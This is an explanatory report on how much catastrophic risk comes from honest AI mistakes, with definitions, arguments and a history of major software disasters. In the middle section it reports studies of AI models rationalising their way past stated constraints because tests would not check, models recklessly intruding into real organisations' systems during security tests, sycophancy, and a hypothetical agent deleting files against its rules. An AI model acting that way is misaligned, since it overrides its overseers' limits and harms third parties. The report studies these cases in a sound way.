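# How much catastrophic risk comes from AI mistakes without misalignment or misuse

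## What counts as an AI mistake, and what counts as a catastrophe?

In AI safety research, a mistake is harm that an AI system causes without knowing it will do so, and that neither the user nor the developer intended. Much of the research on the most serious dangers of AI is about other causes of harm, mainly people who use AI as a weapon and AI systems that work against their developers. Whether a capable, well-intentioned system that nobody is misusing could also cause a catastrophe by mistake depends a good deal on definitions. Researchers define "mistake" differently, and they set the threshold for "catastrophe" anywhere from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions.

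### Four sources of harm

At the AI company Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sorted the harms that AI could cause partly by asking who, if anyone, has bad intent. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system at or above the level of the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk:

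- Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure is an example.
- Misalignment is an AI system knowingly acting against what its developer intends, for instance by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny although the system has the information that they are wrong.
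- A mistake is harm that the system did not know would follow. In the paper's example, an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) runs a power grid, is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a blackout.
- Structural risk is harm from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems over time, which changing any one of them would not have prevented. A gradual loss of human control, as AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, would belong here.

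The areas overlap, and Shah and colleagues warn against treating them as a complete classification. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off the company's servers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The list is meant to group harms that call for similar remedies. A hostile user calls for access controls, but a mistake involves no adversary, so the remedy is testing and ordinary safety engineering.

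To count as a mistake, the harmful outputs must also form a sequence short enough that the surrounding society stays roughly constant while the system produces them. Harm that builds up slowly, so that people in principle have plenty of time to counteract it, counts as structural.

### What a system "knows"

This scheme depends mostly on the word "knowing", which Shah and colleagues interpret very broadly. They call the reason for a harm intrinsic if the system could in principle have predicted it, meaning that the reason is present somewhere in the system or its training process. A reason qualifies if researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activations) to detect it, even if the system can't put it into words. Intrinsic reasons may come from faulty training inputs, such as wrong data or badly chosen rewards, or from flawed beliefs and goals that the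 system acquired in some other way. They classify a harm as misalignment if it has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse.

An extrinsic reason is a fact about the outside world that never reached the system. In the paper's example, an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the joke is a mistake because the user is at a funeral, even though nobody told the AI.

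More serious cases follow the same pattern. Doctors often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a bad decision because it lacks a fact that everyone on the ward knows. Another system might design a new chemical compound as requested, without knowing that the compound is destructive. Even a perfect inspection of that system would reveal nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the compound's chemistry. The distinction matters in practice because examiners can in principle find misalignment by studying the model, but have to study the setting in which it works to find possible mistakes.

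Shah and colleagues give another example of a mistake, in which an AI system took sarcasm for serious advice and suggested glue to make cheese stick to a pizza. This example fits less well, because systems can learn to recognise sarcasm, and a better one might well have recognised it in the same text. Whether the reason was extrinsic then depends on what this particular system could have predicted, which is hard to establish. The boundary also moves as systems improve. If a more capable grid agent could infer the worn line's condition from its existing sensor readings and overloads the line anyway, the same blackout is no longer a mistake under this test.

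### Trying to do what the operator wants

Many alignment researchers use a different concept, intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails for lack of knowledge or skill. An AI assistant that books the wrong hotel because it misjudged its operator's taste is still intent-aligned. An intent-aligned system could also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or act on a false moral belief. It could even build a more powerful successor that turns out not to be aligned, while sincerely trying to build one that is.

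The two approaches classify sincere error differently. If training convinces a system that some harmful action is good, Shah and colleagues call the result misalignment because the cause lies in the training. They explicitly include a model that "honestly believes" its developer is wrong. Under intent alignment, the classification depends on what the system is trying to do. It is misaligned if it overrides its operator to pursue its own idea of the good, but aligned and mistaken if it wrongly believes its operator wants the harmful action. However, what a machine is trying to do is not much easier to observe than what it knows, and at some point being badly wrong about what a person wants amounts to pursuing something else.

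Other schemes do not draw this line. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, whose 2019 article Shah and colleagues cite for the idea of structural risk, divided AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure, with no separate heading for misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a category of "malfunctions", in which AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. That description covers both the overloaded power line and a system that deceives its developers. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) give accidents no category of their own. They treat them as an amplifier, like competitive pressure, that makes every other kind of risk more likely and more severe.

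### Cases near the line

Shah and colleagues class sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, as misalignment, although it can look like ordinary poor judgement. They cite an experiment in which users said whether they liked an argument before asking a model to assess it, and the model's assessment matched the user's view 80% of the time. The causes are probably intrinsic to the model, in that human raters rewarded agreement during training and some part of the model infers the user's feelings and skews the assessment to match. So if an AI adviser tells a minister that a ruinous plan is sound because the minister plainly likes it, the resulting harm counts as misalignment. It counts as a mistake if the adviser says the same thing because it never received a crucial report, though the minister would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

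An agent that breaks a stated rule while trying to help is harder to classify. For example, a coding agent might delete files to fix a fault for its user, even though its instructions forbid deleting files. The agent had been given the rule, so the reason for the harm can hardly be extrinsic. But one could still argue that the agent misjudged the rule's scope and sincerely expected its user to approve, in which case it would still be intent-aligned.

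In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its Claude models that used a classifier to search training episodes for cases where a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In about two fifths of the flagged episodes, the model's excuse was roughly that the tests would not check. A model that had merely misunderstood its instructions would not reason this way. In other episodes, the model found a loophole in the wording of the rule. This is closer to an error of interpretation, although it is suspicious that the interpretation was so convenient. No single label therefore fits all rule-breaking of this kind.

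The same assessment covers a much more serious case, on which Anthropic changed its mind within weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged at the time that this was closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models were acting on a false belief that came from their own instructions, which would make the intrusions similar to the joke at the funeral.

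By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had listed two alignment problems alongside the security failure. In its September assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic went further and called the models' behaviour misaligned. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

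The details differ from model to model. Investigators re-ran parts of the episode involving Claude Mythos 5 and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead far less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its mistake looks more like an error about permission. A third, internal model tested whether the internet was real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped once it discovered its error, though further re-runs suggested that stopping may have been luck.

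Even a sincere false belief would not settle whether the incidents were mistakes under DeepMind's test. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. A bias that comes from training is intrinsic to the model, whereas the false statement in the prompt and the open connection were faults outside it, so the incidents seem to have both kinds of cause. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. This matters for other companies too, because a system's own account is often the most readily available evidence that an error was honest. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

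The size of the "mistakes" category therefore depends largely on how it is defined. If sycophancy, biased reasoning and false moral beliefs acquired in training all count as misalignment, the category mostly covers missing information and consequences that the system could not have foreseen. If every harm a system causes without hostile aims counts as a mistake, the category includes a large share of what can go wrong with AI. Two researchers could agree on every scenario and its probability and still report very different figures for the risk from mistakes. This report uses the narrower definition, but the moral and philosophical errors of a system that is trying to help remain relevant even where they would count as misalignment under DeepMind's test.

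### How large is a catastrophe?

Definitions of catastrophe vary even more. Shah and colleagues define "severe harm" as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, without giving a number. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Grey and Segerie use a similar fraction but count people affected, not only people killed, and they class a regional power outage as a local harm.

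A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, some 16 million times the Californian figure. The claim that mistakes cannot cause a catastrophe may well be false at one end of that range and true at the other. Three levels of severity help to keep such claims apart. They are this reference's own yardstick and have no official standing:

- A disaster causes at least about 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.
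- A mass catastrophe causes at least about a million deaths, or comparable harm.
- An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future value.

The lowest level stays close to SB 53. The middle level starts far below the forecasters' threshold of a tenth of humanity, because even the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, would not meet that threshold. The highest level includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Grey and Segerie point out that this level differs in practice because nobody can learn from such an error and build better safeguards afterwards.

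### What a large accident needs

A wrong output by itself rarely hurts many people. A large accident requires five conditions. The system must make an error. The system, or a person who relies on it, must have the authority to act on that error. Safeguards and human overseers must fail to catch it in time. The harm must then spread, whether through connected systems, many copies of the same model making the same error, or a single action with very wide effects. Finally, the harm must be irreversible, or take too long and cost too much to undo.

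In the power-grid example, the harm depends heavily on the later conditions. An agent that only recommends how to route electricity can be just as wrong about the worn line as one that controls the switches, but an engineer may know about the maintenance and ignore the advice. If the agent does control the switches, automatic protection may still disconnect the line before it burns out. If that fails too, the broken line may cut power to a district for an evening, or its load may shift to neighbouring lines until they fail in turn. Restoring power does not reverse the deaths of patients whose equipment stopped, and an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition.

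In terms of probability, the chance that a given decision ends in a large accident is the chance of an error, multiplied by the chance of each further condition given that the earlier ones hold:

P(large accident) = P(error) × P(authority | error) × P(not caught | error, authority) × P(spread | the first three) × P(irreversible | the first four)

If every factor were one in ten, an invented figure, one decision in 100,000 would end in a large accident, and a system that made a million such decisions a day would cause ten. The factors need to be conditional probabilities because the same circumstances can raise several of them at once. In an emergency, for instance, a system may face conditions it has never met, which makes an error more likely, while its operators have less time to check what it does.

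## Why do many researchers expect AI mistakes to stay local and correctable?

Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI risk often pay little attention to mistakes. They expect AI systems to make many errors, but they think people or safeguards will catch the serious ones before the damage spreads or becomes permanent. Shah and colleagues conclude that severe harm is "significantly less likely" to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, which is partly why they leave mistakes out of the rest of their safety plan.

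### Errors without an enemy

Their argument starts from the fact that a mistake has no adversary behind it. An attacker searches for the weak point in a set of safeguards, while an honest error can only hit it by chance. Suppose a chemical plant's safety system fails in 1 of every 10,000 situations. A saboteur who learns which one can create it deliberately, but a confused operator would have to reach it by accident.

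They therefore expect defences against attackers to stop mistakes too. A water company might cap the chlorine dose so that a hacker can't poison the supply, and the same cap would stop a well-meaning AI agent that misplaced a decimal point. Fields where accidents are a bigger concern than attacks, such as heavy industry, generally have safety engineering instead. Shah and colleagues argue that such practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that they should work about as well for AI mistakes. They admit that the record is good partly because the bar for severe harm is so high. Well-meaning experts have also made some very large errors.

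Mistakes also come from a lack of capability or information, so better AI systems should make fewer of them. Greater capability is less reassuring about misuse or misalignment, because it can make a hostile user or system more dangerous.

The researchers think a small number of non-hostile actions can rarely cause severe harm. The paper names two settings where severe harm from a mistake seems most plausible. The first is original research, where an AI system might develop a technology without realising it is harmful. Mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, could have been an example if scientists had not already warned of the danger. The second is the military, where extreme stakes and strong competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks.

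They propose four remedies:

- Developers can make AI systems more capable, which addresses the cause of many mistakes directly.
- Governments and companies can keep AI out of settings with extreme stakes. The paper's example is the position of the American and Chinese leaders that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Engineers can add a shield, a separate system that checks whether each action is safe before it takes effect. An AI system that cooled data centres used one to stay within safe operating limits.
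- Developers can deploy a system in stages, testing it at gradually higher stakes and fixing the problems they find, as with self-driving cars.

A shield works best when someone can specify in advance which actions are safe. An engineer can set a maximum temperature for a data centre, but no comparable limit separates a safe new compound from a dangerous one. Developers also have trouble ruling out rare failures through testing. To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million decisions, they need about three million test decisions without a failure, under conditions that match real use.

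Staged deployment also depends on each stage revealing the problems of the next. Shah and colleagues expect AI capabilities to grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, which would make such testing informative. But they don't expect smooth growth over calendar time, because AI systems may speed up AI research. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, Filan said he would have expected step-by-step testing to be hard when progress is that fast. Shah and colleagues answer that AI systems may have to do more of the safety work. Some of the checking would then be open to AI mistakes.

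### Does competence take care of itself?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the idea of intent alignment to separate an AI system's motives from its competence. If a system is trying to help, improving its knowledge and ability makes it a better assistant. For example, an assistant that knows its operator well is less likely to misjudge what the operator wants. Christiano therefore regards motives as the more urgent problem, since greater competence would not fix bad ones. But he said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that AI could go badly in ways other than misalignment, though he thinks about alignment most often.

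Critics of this division object that it treats some crucial problems, such as helping people understand their own values, as matters of competence, which makes them look less pressing. A system could also build a sophisticated plan on an honest mistake, with disastrous results. Defenders reply that this would be surprising, especially if developers train the system to accept correction. If a system can predict that its operator would veto an irreversible step, it should not take that step.

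That reply is convincing for errors that the system can identify as risky, but much less so if the system doesn't detect that a step is irreversible, or if the operator shares the false belief and approves the step.

### Slow adoption and local harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case more on institutions than on the AI systems themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because its benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it. Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. They had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language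 models.

Organisations have good reason for this caution, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already recognised the condition. This example is less reassuring than the survey, because hospitals were already using the tool.

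Regulators and markets also push companies to make their systems safe. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, for example, and self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly testing could expand. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that safer car companies did better commercially. Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence, and safety problems contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations in general to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before they trust a system with consequential ones.

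They also expect the harm from badly regulated AI to fall mainly on the country that failed to regulate it, which gives governments a selfish reason to insist on safety. They compare this to nuclear power, where local accidents produced a powerful backlash and there was no equivalent of the nuclear arms race. But a local accident can still be large. A single reactor or chemical plant could easily cause 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, enough to count as a disaster. So this is mainly an argument against expecting mass or existential catastrophe.

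Even where AI takes on important work, Narayanan and Kapoor see many ways to control it. Operators can give a system access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt it when a reading passes a set limit, and design its actions to be reversible. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that such control doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

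The two exclude military AI from their analysis, and they concede that an AI agent in charge of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They also discuss social media, where companies deployed recommendation algorithms widely, researchers still disagree about the harm, and regulators acted slowly. It is usually much clearer which product failed when a car crashes, so their optimism applies best to errors with visible, traceable effects. As of April 2025, they had not seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but they called the adoption rate a key figure to track.

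### When the error comes from a trusted agent

Many defences against attackers work by keeping outsiders out. A bank's login system stops a thief who has no password, but an AI agent that pays the bank's invoices has been given one. If the agent sends a large payment to the wrong supplier, it triggers no intrusion alarm. The chlorine cap is different because it limits the action, whoever takes it. So the inference from attackers to mistakes holds for only some defences.

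DeepMind's plan for misalignment partly answers this objection. It treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions, which would also limit honest errors. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) add in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that a monitor should reject or flag an action when it is unsure whether the action is safe. However, a monitor that looks for signs of bad intent would find none in an honest mistake. And if the agent went wrong because nobody recorded a crucial fact, the monitor may lack that fact too and register no extra uncertainty.

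The number of decisions AI systems make also weakens the comparison with attackers. Attacks are fairly rare, but a widely used AI system could make a million decisions a day. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of hitting a gap in the safeguards, about 100 would do so each day. Most of those errors would be harmless, but the low odds of any one decision hitting a gap offer less protection than the example of a single confused operator suggests.

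### Will people keep applying the safeguards?

Shah and colleagues argue that safety engineering will contain AI mistakes "as long as we continue to apply" it. They discuss competitive pressure mainly as a military problem, but elsewhere in the paper they warn of a general race to the bottom on safety. Grey and Segerie likewise expect standard practices to reduce accidents significantly "when properly implemented". They complain that AI developers often follow the habits of consumer software, where a failure is usually an inconvenience.

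Human approval is especially vulnerable to this pressure. Dragan and colleagues endorse a human check on consequential actions. Narayanan and Kapoor are otherwise optimistic, but they think that if a person must approve every action, usually either the reviewer will stop checking carefully or the process will lose out to a cheaper, less safe one.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies face the same structural pressures as the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX. They also argue that an organisation can complete all its safety procedures and still produce a catastrophe. All three cases ended in a serious accident, so they can't show how often similar organisations avoid one. None came close to a mass catastrophe, which fits DeepMind's view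 that severe harm from human mistakes is extremely unlikely.

### Better systems, bigger tasks

More capable systems probably make fewer errors on a given task, but people also give them harder and longer tasks. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, and its operator gives it ten-step tasks. About 10% of its tasks will contain a serious error. If a better system cuts the rate to 0.1% but works on tasks of 1,000 steps, about 63% of its tasks will contain one. So the share of tasks with a serious error can rise even when the error rate per step falls tenfold. These figures are invented, and they assume that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself.

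Reliability also seems to have improved more slowly than capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports only small overall gains in reliability over 24 months of model development, although the newest models' confidence was generally a better guide to whether they were right. An agent can be capable of a task without doing it reliably. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, but it will succeed in all ten only about 35% of the time. One success is enough for a mathematician looking for a correct proof, but the operator of a power grid cares about how often every attempt succeeds.

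A more capable AI system can still lack facts it needs, although it may know when to ask for them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the potential harm from mistakes grows significantly as AI systems take more actions in the world. They also say that splitting a large task into nested parts can create new errors, because the system working on one part may not know the goals and constraints of the whole. They compare this to the *Challenger* disaster, in which upper management did not take engineers' detailed concerns seriously enough.

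*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common measure of a model's accuracy, argues that safety depends on the whole setting in which people use a model. Seat belts, for example, prevent many injuries in a crash by keeping passengers from hitting the inside of the car. This argument counts against relying on capability alone, but it supports using shields and other controls outside the model.

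### What the case needs to be true

None of these researchers quantifies the risk from mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Shah and colleagues give only their ranking, which concerns incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. A ranking doesn't show how large the absolute risk is. For example, if misalignment had a 10% chance of causing such harm, mistakes could be five times less likely to cause it and still have a 2% chance. The ranking also depends on their definition of misalignment, which includes many sincere errors.

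The optimistic case makes several claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- Organisations don't give AI systems authority faster than the systems become reliable enough to use it.
- People or automatic safeguards catch serious errors while the damage is still reversible.
- A failure in one place rarely sets off failures elsewhere, and copies of the same model rarely make the same serious error at once.
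- Systems that perform well in ordinary conditions also cope with rare emergencies, or people keep them out of such emergencies.
- Few settings allow a handful of honest errors to cause severe harm, and the safeguards in those settings hold despite competition.

These do not all have to hold everywhere, because one effective barrier can stop an error from becoming a catastrophe. Scattered failures of individual safeguards would therefore weaken the case only a little, but evidence that one cause can defeat several safeguards together would weaken it much more.

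## How large have software and automation disasters been?

Few AI systems have held real authority for long, so their accident record is short. Conventional software has a longer record because people have trusted it with aircraft, medical machines, markets and public money for roughly 50 years. A conventional program has no aims and cannot foresee the effects of its output, so when it causes harm that nobody wanted, the failure fits the definition of a mistake well. The worst well-documented cases have killed hundreds of people or cost billions of dollars. These cases are famous because they were so bad, which makes them better evidence of how large such failures get than of how often they happen.

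### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it made unintended trades over about 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) attributes the trades to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

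The code, called Power Peg, belonged to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. A counter tracked the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop. In July 2012 engineers installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

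When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg instead of the new code and sent the same orders over and over. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't review them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Senior staff saw the position grow, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While the program kept trading, engineers looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

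This case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that simple external controls can contain automated errors, because an automatic cutoff at the account's limit would probably have kept the loss trivial. But a federal rule already required such controls, and Knight had assessed itself and concluded that it complied. Ten months earlier, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data, and afterward it had guarded only against that particular fault. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

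The trading losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. Society as a whole probably lost less than Knight did, because much of the money went to other traders.

### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office, the state-owned company responsible for Britain's post offices, began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made it look as if money was missing from a branch. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the rollout. The Post Office nevertheless maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate" for practically the whole life of the system.

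Postmasters, who run branches under contract, were liable for apparent losses. The Post Office and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland also prosecuted people for theft, false accounting or fraud using Horizon data. The inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people based on this evidence. Thousands more lost their contracts or paid for losses that did not exist.

The process helped to hide the error. When a postmaster paid the supposed shortfall, the accounts balanced again, which removed the most visible sign that something was wrong. Defendants could often improve their chances of avoiding prison by admitting false accounting instead of fighting a theft charge, and according to the inquiry, there is little doubt that many lawyers advised them to do so. But after a guilty plea, no court had to test the data. Postmasters complained almost from the beginning, and members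 of Parliament supported them, but the Post Office resisted until a group of about 555 claimants won in court in 2019, two decades after the rollout.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion (well over $2 billion) by the end of September 2026. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry could not definitively establish whether Horizon caused those deaths, but considers it a real possibility. At least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

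It is debatable how much of this harm came from a mistake. The bugs were presumably honest errors, but the inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce false losses. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives have interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution. A fairly ordinary software fault became a disaster because the Post Office treated Horizon's output as proof and kept defending it. A circuit breaker of the kind Knight lacked would not have helped, since each false shortfall looked like an ordinary case of theft or carelessness. The harm was also only partly reversible, because quashing convictions and paying compensation cannot undo the years people spent in prison.

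### Other major failures

Two accidents, one military and one in spaceflight, happened after people used working software in conditions its designers had not planned for. The first involved the Patriot, an American air-defence system designed to run for only a few hours in one place. In February 1991, a Patriot at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud missile approached. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the computer converted time with limited precision, and the error grew the longer it ran. After 100 hours the clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels at around five times the speed of sound, so this shifted the radar's search area by 687 metres. The Patriot did not fire, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers.

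The Army had received Israeli data showing the problem two weeks before the Scud attack on Dhahran. Restarting the computer took about a minute and would have reset the clock, but the Army warned users only about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Early detection was not enough because the people who needed the information did not get it in a usable form. The Patriot might have missed the Scud even without the fault, so the software's share of the 28 deaths is uncertain.

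The European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which had a slower early trajectory. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) explains that about 37 seconds into the first flight, a number related to horizontal speed exceeded 32,767, the most its 16-bit format could hold, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier because it ran identical software. The rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself. The calculation that failed was needed only before lift-off. Engineers could have exposed the fault by simulating the new trajectory on the ground, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced such simulations among the changes made afterwards.

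In two other cases, the makers' assumptions delayed the discovery of a deadly fault. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some of them. One cause was race conditions, which are faults where the result depends on the exact timing of operations. According to SEBoK's *Medical Radiation*, the manufacturer's technical managers did not believe the machine could cause an overdose. One patient in Washington State developed a striped reddening of the skin in December 1985 and continued to receive treatment. Leveson and Turner found that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until after later accidents were understood.

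The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS system could automatically push the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading, leaving pilots to recognise the problem and react in time. According to Business Jet Traveler's summary, a congressional report criticised Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would respond. The first crash killed 189 people in October 2018, and a second killed 157 less than five months later (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, Levin (2020) reported that Boeing lost billions of dollars. Investigators also blamed deception by the company and errors in government oversight, according to Levin, so this, like Horizon, was more than an innocent software error.

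Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows that a program can work as designed and still do great harm. The scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with the income they had reported while claiming benefits. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they correctly reported earning nothing. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

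The fastest and most widespread of these failures began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. CrowdStrike found that the update called for 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing value crashed the machine. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

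| Case | Cause | Time to detection | Deaths or losses | What stopped the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Timing faults in control software | 19 months from first to last known overdose | Six massive overdoses, some fatal | Hospitals stopped routine use |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Clock error that grew with running time | Two weeks before the attack | 28 deaths | Corrected software, a day too late |
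| Ariane 5, 1996 | Number too large for its format | Immediate, but too late to recover | Rocket and four satellites | Automatic self-destruction |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code left on one server | Unread warnings before the market opened | Over $460 million | Staff halted the orders after 45 minutes |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Automatic nose-down system and wrong assumptions about pilots | Under five months between the crashes | 346 deaths and billions of dollars | Worldwide grounding |
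| Horizon, from 1999 | Bugs that created false shortfalls | Known to some before rollout; 20 years to a court ruling | About 1,000 convictions, £1.73 billion in redress, 13 reported suicides | Group lawsuit |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Invalid averaging of income | About four years | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts | Legal challenge |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Mismatch in a security update | Withdrawn after 78 minutes | 8.5 million crashed computers, an estimated $5.4 billion | Withdrawal, then manual repair |

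### How close is this to a mass catastrophe?

Under the three levels of severity, the 737 MAX counts as a disaster because of its death toll, and Horizon and CrowdStrike count because of their cost. Robodebt is borderline. The unlawful debts exceeded a billion US dollars, but the government collected less than half of that and later agreed to repay what it had collected. Therac-25, the Patriot failure, Ariane 5 and Knight Capital fall below the threshold, at least on the usual estimates of their cost.

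None of these failures came close to a mass catastrophe. The threshold of a million deaths is about 2,900 times the death toll of the 737 MAX crashes. At ten million dollars per life, close to the figure US agencies use, a million deaths equal a loss of ten trillion dollars, nearly 2,000 times the estimated loss from the CrowdStrike outage. Adding failures that spread through networks, such as the 2003 North American blackout, would not change this conclusion. The closest to an exception are the false alarms of nuclear attack that faulty computers have produced, but nobody launched a missile in response.

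Official records may miss some harm. Investigators can count the people on a crashed aircraft much more easily than the patients who died because a hospital's computers were down. Still, it's very unlikely that a single software failure has killed a million people unnoticed.

### What can 50 years without a catastrophe prove?

The absence of a mass catastrophe from software so far is weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. Suppose that such a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of seeing none in n years is then (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if an event has not happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. By the same rule, developers need about three million tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

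For 50 years, the bound is 3/50, or 6% a year. At that rate, the chance of a mass catastrophe within ten years would be 46%. Higher rates are hard to reconcile with the record, but the record doesn't suggest that the true rate is as high as 6%. Even a rate of 1% a year would be very serious, and it would produce 50 years without a catastrophe about 60% of the time. The early years are also weaker evidence, because software controlled much less of the world in the 1970s than it does now.

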